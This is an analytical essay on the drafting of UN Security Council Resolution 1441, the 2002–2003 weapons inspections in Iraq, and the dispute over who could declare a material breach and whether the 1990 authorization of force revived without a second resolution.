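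France and Russia got "or" changed to "and" in paragraph 4. Levitte, the French ambassador, had argued that "or" would let a Council member trigger a meeting without the inspectors, and that members would then send in conflicting reports. The British agreed to the change, but their instructions, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, were to keep "or" in paragraph 12 so that a government, as well as the inspectors, could report to the Council. Each side could therefore cite wording that supported its position.

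Russia also had "restore" changed to "secure" in paragraph 12's phrase "restore international peace and security". Lavrov said it was not clear that peace needed restoring. Resolution 678 had also used "restore", and Kirgis thought removing the word could imply that the situation was no longer the one in which the Council had authorized war. These two small changes may have won the last votes. Press reports collected by Scott suggest that they persuaded President Putin late on 7 November. Syria, the only Arab state on the Council, decided to support the resolution the next morning, minutes before the vote, after telephone calls from the UN Secretary-General and President Chirac.

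On 7 November, Putin and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, discussed who would establish a material breach under paragraph 4. Blair answered that if there was a breach, the matter would come back to the Council for discussion, which assumes that somebody has already found one. Members of parliament asked Straw the same question that day. Straw, who had earlier described the procedure as complicated but clear, replied that it would become obvious whether there had been a material breach. He said the text did not define the term because it was "a term of art familiar in international law".

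### What governments said when they voted

Every Council member explained its vote on Resolution 1441 afterwards, and China, France and Russia also issued a joint statement. The table sets out the main positions, using the records that Scott and Kanetake quote.

| Statement of 8 November 2002 | Who reports a breach | What the Council does next | On the use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The inspectors or a member state | Holds "discussions" | No "automaticity", but the text "does not constrain any Member State" from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions |
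| United Kingdom | Not specified | Holds a "discussion", then should "meet its responsibilities" | No "automaticity", but Britain will see that Iraq is disarmed, "we trust, with other Members" |
| France | The heads of the inspection bodies | Evaluates "the seriousness of the violations" and draws conclusions | Only as a last recourse, with the Council in control at each stage |
| Russia | The heads of the inspection bodies | Considers the situation | No automatic use of force; members should resist "unilateral interpretation" |
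| China, France and Russia jointly | The inspectors | Takes "a position" on the basis of the report | The text "excludes any automaticity" |
| Mexico | The inspectors | Determines the nature of the failure, judges the danger to peace and decides what to do | Only with "prior explicit authorization" from the Council |

Everyone rejected "automaticity", the idea that a breach would lead automatically to war. But a government can reject that idea and still believe that it may go to war after a Council meeting that decides nothing. The American and British statements are consistent with that belief, because they promised a discussion but did not promise to abide by a decision. Negroponte went further and said that if the Council failed to "act decisively", the resolution would not prevent any state from acting.

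The opposing states' statements were less explicit than their later position would suggest. In October Greenstock had warned Negroponte that the explanations of vote would probably make it "unequivocally clear there needed to be a second resolution". They were not quite that clear. Scott found that only Mexico specifically said that force required explicit prior authorization, although Ireland and Syria left little doubt that they agreed. He describes China, France and Russia as "somewhat more oblique", and suggests that they may have held back because Iraq was the main audience. Publicly insisting on a second vote would have shown Baghdad that the threat was weaker than it looked.

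Even governments on the same side of the argument disagreed about who should assess a violation. France said the Council would evaluate how serious it was. Ireland expected the inspectors to give the Council their "assessment of any material breach". The Council would then examine the matter and decide on any action. France also welcomed the disappearance of "all ambiguity" about the Council's role, although its foreign minister had accepted three weeks earlier that some ambiguity was necessary.

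### Was the ambiguity useful?

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the resolution was a compromise containing drafting "fixes", which the Council needed because the American position could not be reconciled with those of France and Russia. These were deliberately ambiguous about how serious Iraq's non-compliance had to be to count as a material breach, who would determine that, and whether a second resolution would have to authorize force. The Inquiry relied mainly on British papers and witnesses, so it is a better guide to British intentions than to French or Russian ones. There is still strong evidence that the negotiators knowingly left open the question of who decides. As early as September, Greenstock had predicted disputes over "what constitutes an Iraqi sin of sufficient gravity". On 1 November he suggested deleting paragraph 4, because any version the others would accept would have the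 Council "establish" or "assess" a breach, which would limit Britain's flexibility.

Some people regard this ambiguity as good diplomacy. Kanetake lists Michael Byers's 2004 article *Agreeing to Disagree*, whose subtitle refers to "intentional ambiguity", among the leading comments on the resolution. Pattison makes a practical case for such drafting. He told the Inquiry that states write Council resolutions to protect their political positions, and that the texts often contain compromises that let each side claim its own position is protected. His example is Resolution 242 of 1967, which called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The drafters deliberately left out "the" and "all", and the Council adopted the text unanimously.

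Without the ambiguity, the Security Council would probably have passed no resolution in the autumn of 2002. Greenstock thought on 1 November that China, France and Russia might be close to a triple veto. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had told the British that Washington was ready to act alone. The compromise put inspectors back in Iraq before the end of November, with wider powers and the Council's unanimous support. If Iraq had then satisfied everybody, nobody would have needed to know who was entitled to declare a breach. Leaving a question open is sensible if it may never come up and if settling it would prevent any agreement.

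That defence is weaker for Resolution 1441 than for Resolution 242. The earlier text left the extent of a withdrawal to later negotiation and set no deadline for settling it. Resolution 1441 required inspections to resume within 45 days and the inspectors to update the Council 60 days after that, but it left open what would follow. Meanwhile, Britain had offered ground forces for American planning, and British and American officials were discussing a campaign that might begin in early January. The open question was likely to come up within months, when the governments concerned would have troops in place and much less room to compromise.

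The ambiguity also confused some of the people who had negotiated it. An agreement to disagree is supposed to let each government keep its own interpretation, but the British government did not have a single interpretation. Pattison believed Britain had obtained sufficient legal authority for war, whereas Wood had advised Straw two days before the vote that the text neither authorized force nor revived the 1990 authorization.

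Blair's advisers looked for a way to keep the public text vague and settle the consequence of a violation privately. They proposed that the permanent members agree in advance on a short second resolution, which they would introduce if Iraq violated the first. Rice doubted that this would work, because she expected France or Russia to "quibble" about whether a given violation was grave enough to trigger it. The private agreement would still have left open who decided whether Iraq's conduct warranted the consequence.

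## Who decided that Iraq was in breach?

On 12 November 2002, four days after the Council adopted Resolution 1441, Straw telephoned Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General and the British government's chief legal adviser. Straw said the Council was basically telling Iraq to "comply or else". Goldsmith replied that "the question was who was to decide the 'or else'", according to the note of the call in the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*. He thought the resolution implied that the Council would decide whether Iraq was in material breach. Straw pointed out that the Council could have written this into the text but had not.

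### A breach found in the declaration

The vice president's counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the president authoritative legal opinions, whether a false statement or omission in Iraq's declaration would by itself be a further material breach. John Yoo, one of the office's deputies, finished a memorandum in reply on 7 December, the day before the declaration was due and before his office had seen it. The memorandum, *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), concluded that either would be a further material breach, but did not say what would count as a false statement or omission.

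Yoo had to account for the "and" in paragraph 4, which joins false statements to a failure to comply. He cited American cases going back to 1865 in which judges read "and" as "or" to serve a text's purpose. If a breach required both, he argued, Iraq could declare its weapons honestly and then shut out the inspectors, or even attack them, without committing a further breach. This is a good argument that a refusal to cooperate must be enough on its own, but a weaker one that any omission must be enough. Yoo also wrote that nothing in the record from before the vote supported requiring both.

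The memorandum also settled, for the US government, who could decide whether Iraq had committed a material breach. Yoo repeated his office's earlier advice that the president, who represents the United States in foreign affairs, could make that decision.

Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages on 7 December. On 19 December Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, announced that Iraq's omissions put it in material breach. The United States did not go to war over this, and the inspections continued. UN News' *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors* (2003) reported that Negroponte repeated the accusation in January, saying the omissions "in our view constitute a further material breach". The words "in our view" left room for other governments to disagree.

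Some of those governments were badly placed to judge. Syria's ambassador said that his delegation had protested by staying out of the Council's discussion of the declaration, because the ten elected members, two-thirds of the Council, had not received the full text and could not evaluate it.

### What the inspectors found

UNMOVIC, which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, resumed inspections on 27 November. In two months it carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, distinguished between cooperation on process and on substance. Iraq had done rather well on process, opening every site the inspectors wanted to see, promptly in all cases but one. But it had fallen short on substance, because it had not answered questions that inspectors had been asking since the 1990s. Blix said that Iraq appeared not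 to have come, "not even today", to "a genuine acceptance" of disarmament.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general of the IAEA, handled the nuclear questions. The table shows the main disputes as he and Blix described them to the Council between January and March 2003.

| Subject | Iraq's account | What the inspectors reported | Latest position by 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Iraq used 19,500 in its war with Iran | An Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000, leaving 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for | Unresolved |
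| VX nerve agent | Iraq made a few tonnes of poor quality, never put it in weapons and destroyed the rest in 1991 | There were signs of higher purity and of use in weapons | Unresolved; Iraq suggested measuring traces of an ingredient it said it had destroyed |
| Anthrax | Iraq made about 8,500 litres and destroyed it in 1991 | There were strong signs that Iraq made more and kept some | Unresolved; Iraq suggested measuring what remained at a dump site |
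| Al Samoud 2 missile | Its final range would be under the permitted 150 km | It had flown 183 km in a test | Prohibited; Iraq had begun destroying its missiles |
| Aluminium tubes | They were for conventional rockets | Documents and interviews supported this | Probably unrelated to uranium enrichment |
| Uranium from Niger | Iraq had not tried to buy any | The documents describing a sale were not authentic | Allegation unfounded |

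Most of the chemical and biological disputes were about missing records. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared and destroyed. He warned the Council not to conclude that the unaccounted-for material existed, but he did not rule out that it did.

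With evidence like this, the result depends on who has to prove what. Iraqi officials told Blix that they should have the benefit of the doubt unless somebody had evidence against them. Blix replied that he did not presume either that Iraq had prohibited weapons or that it had none. But he held that Iraq had to present either the weapons or credible evidence that they had been destroyed, and Negroponte agreed that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. On that view, a country that had destroyed its weapons but lost the records could still be found in breach.

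Some of the gaps in what Iraq disclosed looked deliberate. Iraq resubmitted an old document with a table missing and the pages renumbered. The table had shown imports of about 650 kg of bacterial growth medium, enough by Blix's estimate to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Inspectors also found about 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers.

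The nuclear reports were much more favourable to Iraq. In January, after 139 inspections, ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that he had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. He asked for a few more months, calling them "a valuable investment in peace". On 7 March, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, he reported in an update with the same title that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival. His staff had compared the format, contents and signatures of the supposed Niger contracts with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and they and outside experts concluded that the contracts were not authentic.

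ElBaradei needed less help from Iraq than Blix did. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reported that he thought intrusive inspections can establish whether a state has a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. Blix's experts, however, had little hope of measuring chemicals that Iraq had poured into the ground in 1991.

### Why the inspectors left "breach" to the Council

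The inspectors had no mandate to decide what the Council should do about Iraq, and Blix did not want one. In January he described his update as part of "an assessment by the Council and its Members" and called UNMOVIC a subsidiary body of the Council. In February he gave a practical reason for staying close to the facts. Governments had secret sources, but inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. On 5 February, Powell had shown the Council satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot as a sign that Iraq was removing evidence before inspections. Blix noted that two of the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

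On 7 March, Blix addressed whether Iraq had cooperated "immediately, unconditionally and actively", as paragraph 9 of the resolution required. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) said that the answers could be seen in his factual descriptions, but he offered more direct ones to anybody who wanted them. He said that Iraq had tried to attach conditions to some inspections but had not persisted. He described its recent initiatives as "active", or even "proactive", but said they could not count as "immediate" cooperation because they came three to four months after the new resolution.

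Under a literal reading of paragraph 4, any failure to cooperate fully was a further material breach, so this last answer came close to a finding against Iraq. Yet Blix also reported more progress than before. Iraq had destroyed 34 Al Samoud 2 missiles under supervision, which he called the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s. Ten of the 38 people his staff had asked for private interviews had accepted the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the week before his report. He estimated that resolving the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". His report could be used to support both sides of the Council's debate. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting, some members pressed for more time and stronger inspections, while others insisted that Iraq had made no strategic decision to comply.

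The inspectors did decide some narrower points. In February, UNMOVIC's missile experts and specialists from several governments reviewed the Al Samoud 2 and agreed unanimously that it could fly more than 150 km. Blix told the Council that the missile was therefore prohibited. He also reported that Iraq had imported 380 missile engines in violation of Resolution 687. ElBaradei said in January that the same resolution prohibited Iraq's attempt to buy the aluminium tubes, even though they seemed to be for ordinary rockets.

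A technical body could rule on the missiles because the limit was a number, much like a limit of 10²⁶ operations. "Full" cooperation had no such measure. On 7 March, Blix offered a partial substitute, a list of unresolved issues with the steps Iraq could take to settle each one. The Council could then have judged cooperation by how many issues Iraq resolved.

### The second resolution

On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain asked the Council to decide, in a short resolution, that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. On 7 March they proposed a revised draft, under which Iraq would have failed unless the Council concluded by 17 March that the country was cooperating fully, unconditionally, immediately and actively and was surrendering its prohibited weapons.

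The revised draft would have established Iraq's failure by default unless the Council concluded within ten days that Iraq was complying. Resolution 1441 had no such rule. That conclusion needed nine votes and no veto, so either the United States or Britain could have blocked it alone. France and Russia could therefore be sure of stopping the process only when the Council voted on the draft itself.

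The sponsors never secured the nine votes they needed. Only Bulgaria had openly joined them, and President Chirac said on 10 March that France would vote against. The Iraq Inquiry found that by 12 March Blair and Straw had concluded that they had no chance of a majority and might face one or more vetoes. On 13 March Blair and Bush discussed withdrawing the draft on the 17th, after which Bush would give Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. Blair called the haggling in New York frustrating, but said it was "buying the vital time we needed this weekend".

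On 16 March the American, British and Spanish leaders met in the Azores and called for a last diplomatic effort. Greenstock asked the other Council members whether their governments could agree on an ultimatum, and told them he had no instructions on whether to put the draft to a vote. He also agreed with his American and Spanish colleagues that they would announce the next day that a vote had no prospect of success, "casting heavy blame on the French". Before a BBC interview that day, Margaret Beckett, a cabinet minister, had asked Blair why he was not holding the vote. He told her that losing it "might cause legal difficulties". Withdrawing the draft left the Council with no decision either way, whereas a defeat would have put on record that it had declined to find Iraq in breach.

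The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March. In remarks published by the United Nations, ElBaradei said the same day that the US government had advised him late the night before to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad. The inspectors left on 18 March. On 19 March, the day the war began, Blix presented the work programme that would have set out Iraq's remaining disarmament tasks. Blix (2003) later recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the Council "naturally took no decision" on it.

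By then the Council had held several meetings on the inspectors' reports, and those meetings might have satisfied paragraph 12. The Iraq Inquiry saw no evidence that anyone had considered whether the reports counted as reports of Iraqi failure under paragraph 11, or whether the meetings counted as the discussion that paragraph 12 required. Governments thus went to war without establishing whether the procedure they had negotiated in November had been completed.

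### From the Attorney General to the Prime Minister

Britain still needed a legal basis for joining the invasion. Days after the vote on Resolution 1441, Goldsmith had told Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. He offered to give advice immediately, but on 19 December, the day Powell accused Iraq of a material breach, Blair's officials told him that they were not yet asking for it. He gave Blair a draft in January, then discussed the negotiating history with Greenstock and with American government lawyers, who argued that the text did not require a second resolution. On 27 February he told Blair's officials that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one.

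Goldsmith's formal advice, which followed on 7 March, rested on the revival argument, the claim that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms restored the Council's 1990 authorization to use force. As the Iraq Inquiry quotes him, he thought the authorization could be revived only if the Council itself determined that a violation had occurred and considered it serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. He then had to decide whether the Council had already done this in Resolution 1441 or still had to assess what Iraq had done since. A narrow reading of the text supported the view that it had already done so, but the governments' public statements supported the view that a further assessment was needed.

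Goldsmith concluded that a second resolution was the safest course. He thought a reasonable case could be made without one, but he was not confident that a court would agree. That case would hold only with "hard evidence" that Iraq had failed to comply and cooperate, and the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant". He told Blair to consider "extremely carefully" whether the evidence was compelling enough in light of UNMOVIC's latest reports.

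The people who would have to carry out the order needed more than a reasonable case. After a meeting on 11 March, Admiral Boyce, on behalf of the armed forces, asked for a clear statement of whether the war would be lawful. Juliet Wheldon, the government's senior solicitor, did the same for the civil service. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that Britain could lawfully act without another resolution.

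Goldsmith's condition about evidence still had to be met. On 14 March David Brummell, an official in his office, wrote to Matthew Rycroft, Blair's private secretary, that strong evidence of Iraq's failure to comply was "an essential part of the legal basis". Goldsmith understood that Blair believed Iraq had committed further material breaches, but he wanted confirmation "as this is a judgment for the Prime Minister". Rycroft replied the next day that this was "indeed the Prime Minister's unequivocal view". As reasons, he repeated the wording of paragraph 4 but did not identify any false statement, omission or failure to cooperate.

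Goldsmith later defended this division of labour, telling the Inquiry that the Council had determined in advance that any failure by Iraq would be a material breach, so the British government had to decide only whether Iraq had failed. When the Inquiry asked whether Blair could decide that Iraq was in further material breach, Goldsmith answered "No", because only the Council could decide whether a failure was a material breach. However, his office had asked Blair in its letter to confirm that Iraq was in further material breach.

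Goldsmith's distinction works well when the fact is simple. If the Council had declared in advance that any missile with a range over 150 km would be a material breach, a government could have applied the rule by measuring a missile's range. But whether Iraq had cooperated fully was a matter of judgment, and Council members disagreed about it. Goldsmith left this "fact" to Blair, and with it most of the decision about whether Iraq was in breach.

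The arrangement was also circular. Goldsmith said that, like any lawyer, he depended on his client for the facts. His opinion that the war was lawful assumed that Blair had judged Iraq to be in breach. Blair then relied on that opinion to assure the Cabinet and Parliament that the war was lawful. Neither had to set out the evidence of breach in writing for the other.

### What Parliament and the Cabinet heard

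On 17 March Goldsmith published his view as a written answer in the House of Lords. In eight short steps, he reasoned from the 1990 authorization to the conclusion that the authority to use force "has revived and so continues today". On Iraq's conduct, he wrote, "It is plain that Iraq has failed so to comply". Ten days earlier he had told Blair that the same point needed extremely careful consideration. Michael Wood of the Foreign Office told the Inquiry that the lawyers who helped prepare the government's case that weekend were in "advocacy mode" and no longer advising on a decision.

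The Foreign Office published a separate paper with examples of Iraqi non-compliance, drawn largely from the inspectors' own reports. Brummell had warned the officials drafting it that weak examples would damage the legal case and that they could not add better ones afterwards. Officials assembled this evidence to support a conclusion that Blair had already reached.

Blair told the House of Commons on 18 March that all members of the Council accepted that Iraq's declaration was false, and that this was "in itself" a material breach. But Syria's ambassador had said in January that he could not evaluate the declaration. Blair used the same test as Yoo, in which a false declaration is enough. Straw, his foreign secretary, agreed that Iraq was in breach but applied a different test. He told the Inquiry in 2011 that the two conditions in paragraph 4 were "conjunctive", so that a breach required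 both, and that Iraq had met both.

### The Inquiry's criticism

The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* identifies Blair as the person who decided, for the United Kingdom, that Iraq was in breach. Fifteen states had jointly found in November that Iraq was in breach of its earlier obligations, but in March they could not agree on whether it had failed to take its final opportunity. Blair gave the United Kingdom's answer in a letter from his private secretary. Bush did not need such a letter because his own lawyers had already advised that the determination was his to make.

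Blair told the Inquiry that he had gone back over Blix's reports and found it obvious, especially from the problems with interviews, that Iraq's cooperation was not full, immediate or unconditional. He also cited intelligence assessments that Saddam Hussein was pressing people not to cooperate. Straw said he had been comfortable with Blair's judgment and would otherwise have left the Cabinet. Blair's reasons are substantial, and Blix himself had said the cooperation was not immediate. But Blair gave them years later, and no record from March 2003 shows how he weighed them against the progress that Blix and ElBaradei were reporting.

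The Inquiry called Rycroft's reply "perfunctory" and found that the precise grounds for Blair's decision remain unclear. Blair had neither requested nor received considered advice on whether the evidence was good enough. The exchange of letters did not mention the views of UNMOVIC or the IAEA, which Goldsmith had called highly significant a week earlier. The Inquiry said that a committee of senior ministers should have examined the question on the basis of formal advice and reported to the Cabinet, and that Goldsmith should have explained in writing how Britain could conclude that Iraq had failed its final opportunity when most of the Council did not agree.

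The Cabinet met on 17 March with the text of Goldsmith's parliamentary answer. Ministers did not receive his longer advice of 7 March, which gave arguments on both sides, and nobody told them about the letters. Those who had read the longer advice did not ask why his view had changed. The Inquiry rejected a suggestion by Clare Short, one of the ministers present, that the letters were a "side deal", and it found that the Cabinet was not misled. But it thought ministers should have known how uncertain the law was before they endorsed a war.

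The Inquiry criticized how the government reached its decision but did not rule on whether the war was legal. Its criticism would stand even if Blair had been right about Iraq.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for prohibited weapons. Its main report, which Charles Duelfer presented in 2004, concluded that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks. Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year, although searchers found a few old munitions. The group also judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s. Much of what Iraq had told Blix about the fate of its weapons was therefore broadly true, even where Iraq could not prove it. The Solicitors Journal reported that Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the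 Iraq Inquiry, said flawed intelligence had shaped British policy and should have been challenged.

The absence of stockpiles does not show that Iraq had complied. Resolution 1441 required a complete declaration and full cooperation, and a state with no weapons can fail to provide either. David Kay, the group's first leader, told the US Senate in January 2004 that almost everyone had been wrong about the stockpiles. He also said that Iraq had clearly violated Resolution 1441, because his team had found many prohibited activities that Iraq had hidden from the inspectors. Duelfer reported that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

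Kay's finding supports the conclusion that Blair and Bush reached in March 2003, but it cannot justify how they reached it, because his team learned of the hidden activities by questioning Iraqis and searching files after the government had fallen. Kay also did not have to decide whether the concealment was serious enough for war. In March 2003 the governments that favoured an invasion treated unanswered questions about weapons as a sign that the weapons existed, which made Iraq's failure to cooperate look much more dangerous than it was.

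## Could states act on Resolution 1441 without a second Council decision?

On 20 March 2003, the day after the invasion began, the United States and Britain each wrote to the Security Council to justify it. Mary Ellen O'Connell's addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003) summarizes the letters. The United States argued that the basis of the 1991 ceasefire no longer existed, which revived the 1990 authorization to use force. Britain invoked a right to enforce the Council's disarmament resolutions. President Bush also claimed self-defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq*. Britain did not, so its case depended entirely on what the Council had already decided.

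### The revival argument

The argument has five premises:

1. In Resolution 678 (1990) the Council authorized the states helping Kuwait to use force, to uphold its resolutions and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 (1991) the Council suspended that authority on conditions, including Iraq's disarmament, but did not end it.
3. A material breach of those conditions ends the suspension.
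4. In Resolution 1441 (2002) the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply.
5. Iraq did not take that opportunity. This was a further material breach, so the 1990 authority revived without a new vote.

Goldsmith's public answer of 17 March 2003 followed nearly the same order. He added that if the Council had wanted to require a further decision before anyone used force, it would have written that into Resolution 1441.

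Britain and the United States reached the same conclusion but disagreed about who could decide that Iraq was in breach. In its paper of March 2003, the Foreign Office accepted that the authority to use force revived only "if the Council determined that Iraq was acting in material breach", so Britain needed the finding in Resolution 1441. Orakhelashvili quotes and criticizes the paper in *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK's Legal Justification*.

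American lawyers took a different view, stated most fully in the Justice Department's *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002). This opinion, which the Office of Legal Counsel finished sixteen days before the Council adopted Resolution 1441, concluded that the United States could "ascertain for itself whether, as an objective fact," Iraq had materially breached the ceasefire. In a further opinion on the day of the vote, the Justice Department (2002) advised that the new resolution did not alter the existing authority to use force. The American argument therefore does not need the fourth premise. Washington may have been able to accept an ambiguous text partly because its lawyers thought the president already had the authority he needed.

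### Did the 1990 authorization survive the ceasefire?

Everyone in this debate accepts that the Council authorized the 1991 war, but they disagree about the purpose of that authorization. The Council had authorized force to implement "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and the Justice Department argued that this broad wording covered the later ceasefire resolution, with its disarmament terms. The department also pointed out that the Council had set no end date, whereas it later set them for Bosnia, Rwanda and Somalia. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, added that the phrase about restoring peace and security would be redundant if it meant only freeing Kuwait.

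Orakhelashvili answers that the only breach of the peace the Council had identified in 1990 was the invasion of Kuwait, so reversing the invasion would restore the peace. The Council took up Iraq's disarmament months later, as a new aim. The word "subsequent" also supports the American case less than it seems to, because it could mean later than Resolution 660, the Council's first demand that Iraq withdraw. By November 1990 the Council had already passed ten more resolutions on the crisis, and the word could refer to those.

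*Bypassing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner, 1999) compares this with Korea. In 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea to repel the attack and "restore international peace and security in the area". When the United States wanted to carry the war into the North, it obtained a new resolution from the General Assembly, because the Soviet Union would have vetoed one in the Council. The United States evidently did not want to rely on the Council's original phrase alone.

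The wording of the two 1991 ceasefire resolutions is also disputed. In Resolution 686, the provisional ceasefire of March, the Council affirmed that its earlier resolutions "continue to have full force and effect". In Resolution 687, a month later, it affirmed them "except as expressly changed" and listed a formal ceasefire among its goals. The Justice Department found nothing in Resolution 687 that expressly changed the authorization to use force. Lobel and Ratner think the formal ceasefire was the change. They note that India and China abstained on Resolution 686 because it left the authorization in effect, but voted for Resolution 687.

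The drafting history of Resolution 687 supports the view that states needed a second Council decision. The first American draft would have let coalition states use "all necessary means" to guarantee Kuwait's border, but the Council rejected this. India's ambassador said the sponsors had explained that the Council would meet if anybody violated the border. It would be strange for the Council to keep that decision for itself while leaving each government free to resume the war over incomplete disarmament.

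The best evidence on the other side is Resolution 949 of 1994, in which the Council reaffirmed Resolution 678, "in particular paragraph 2", which authorizes force. The Council would have had little reason to reaffirm an authorization that had lapsed. But the Council was reacting to Iraqi troops moving towards Kuwait, the danger that had originally led it to authorize force, so the reaffirmation does not show that the authority also covered disarmament.

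### Whose ceasefire was it?

The Justice Department admitted that international law had no clearly established rule on when a state may suspend a ceasefire set by the Council. It reasoned by analogy to treaties and armistices. If the ceasefire were like a treaty among Iraq, Kuwait and the coalition states, any party could suspend it for material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. If it were like an armistice, the Hague Regulations of 1907 would allow one side to denounce it after a serious violation by the other and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately.

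In *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, the State Department lawyers Taft and Buchwald (2003) thought the word "cease-fire" itself implies that one side doesn't have to observe it if the other violates it. The coalition had also stopped fighting before the Council set any terms, when the first President Bush suspended the offensive 100 hours after the ground war began.

Orakhelashvili replies that even if the Council had merely suspended its authorization of force, only the Council could lift the suspension. The Hague Regulations also predate the UN Charter, which prohibits states from using force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Lobel and Ratner quote Shabtai Rosenne, a former legal adviser to Israel's foreign ministry, who held that Israel's armistice agreements were always subordinate to that prohibition. They accept that material breach is an objective matter,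 but they conclude from this that a government's opinion cannot by itself settle whether a breach has occurred, because the opinion has to match the facts.

The treaty analogy has another problem. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can release a state from its obligations under a treaty that has been breached, but the prohibition on attacking Iraq came from the UN Charter. Suspending the ceasefire would have removed the obstacle of Resolution 687 but would not have authorized force. That authority still had to come from Resolution 678, adopted in 1990, so the third premise helps only if the second is true.

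Bowman (2010), in *Iraq*, raises a different objection, that the ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting its terms, not on Iraq complying with them. Paragraph 33 of Resolution 687 made the formal ceasefire effective once Iraq notified the Council of its acceptance. Iraq did so on 6 April 1991, and so met the condition even though it later broke many of its obligations. Bowman argues that a ceasefire conditional on years of good conduct would have allowed any coalition member to restart the war on its own initiative, and would have given Iraq another reason to hide its weapons. Defenders of revival can answer that acceptance means little from a government that then ignores the terms. Bowman replies that formal acceptance still had legal value because it made it much harder for Iraq to contest its obligations later.

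Bowman also points out that about thirty states had cooperated with Kuwait, and if the authority to use force revived for one of them, it revived for all. Suppose Britain had wanted to give the inspectors more time in early 2003, but Syria had decided that Iraq was in breach and prepared to invade. Britain would have had to accept that Syria was entitled to do so, at least until the Council stopped it, and Bowman doubts that it would have. This objection is slightly weaker against the British version of the argument than the American one, because the British version required the Council to find a breach first. But after Resolution 1441, any of the thirty states could have claimed that the Council had done so.

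### Who found the breach in January 1993?

Both sides cite the air strikes of January 1993. Iraq had refused to guarantee the safety of UN aircraft carrying inspectors, and its personnel had crossed into Kuwait without permission. On 8 and 11 January the Council's president issued statements on behalf of its members, finding Iraq in material breach and warning of "serious consequences". All the members must agree to such a statement, but they do not vote on it. On 13 January American, British and French aircraft bombed missile sites in southern Iraq. Four days later the United States fired missiles at a nuclear facility near Baghdad.

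UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said on 14 January that the forces that carried out the first raid had a Council mandate and had complied with the Charter. Taft and Buchwald note that France, which opposed the 2003 war, took part in that raid.

In 1993 the Council found Iraq in breach, and governments chose the military response without a new authorization. This supports the British version of revival well but the American one poorly, because no government had to act on its own finding. Lobel and Ratner note that the Council had also made the findings of material breach in 1991 and 1992, and conclude that only the Council could make them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a body can regularly exercise a power without being the only one to hold it.

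The precedent also has limits for Britain. A few air raids are a much smaller use of force than overthrowing a government. The first raid seems to have been mainly a response to Iraq's deployment of missiles in a no-fly zone that the coalition had declared and no Council resolution had expressly imposed. The statement of 11 January also dealt with the Kuwaiti border, which the Council called "the very core of the conflict", so the strikes do not show that obstructing inspectors was enough by itself to justify force. According to a press report that Lobel and Ratner cite, France complained within days that an American raid had exceeded the Council's resolutions.

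### Who found it in December 1998?

In early 1998 Iraq was again restricting inspections, and the United States and Britain wanted the Council to declare a material breach. The Council repeatedly refused. Lobel and Ratner report that Britain began to argue that it did not need such a resolution only after it became clear that the Council would not adopt one. Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated an agreement on inspections in Baghdad. The Council endorsed it in Resolution 1154 on 2 March and warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq violated it. Members said the sponsors had assured them that the resolution did not automatically authorize force, and Russia told the Council that the text excluded any "hint of automaticity".

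Iraq stopped cooperating at the end of October. In Resolution 1205, on 5 November, the Council condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687, but again did not call it a material breach. On 16 December, a day after the head of the inspectors reported that Iraq was obstructing them, American and British forces began a seventy-hour bombing campaign against about a hundred targets. The United States wrote to the Council that the Council had found similar Iraqi conduct to be a breach before and "need not state these conclusions on each occasion".

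This time the United States and Britain decided for themselves that Iraq was in material breach. The Justice Department acknowledged that the United States had acted without a Council finding of material breach, and cited the episode as evidence that it did not need one. It also argued that a flagrant violation of an essential ceasefire term fits the legal definition of material breach, whatever the Council called it. Lobel and Ratner reply that Council members knew how the two governments would use the words "material breach" and withheld them for that reason. If the Council deliberately avoided the term, governments should not supply it themselves.

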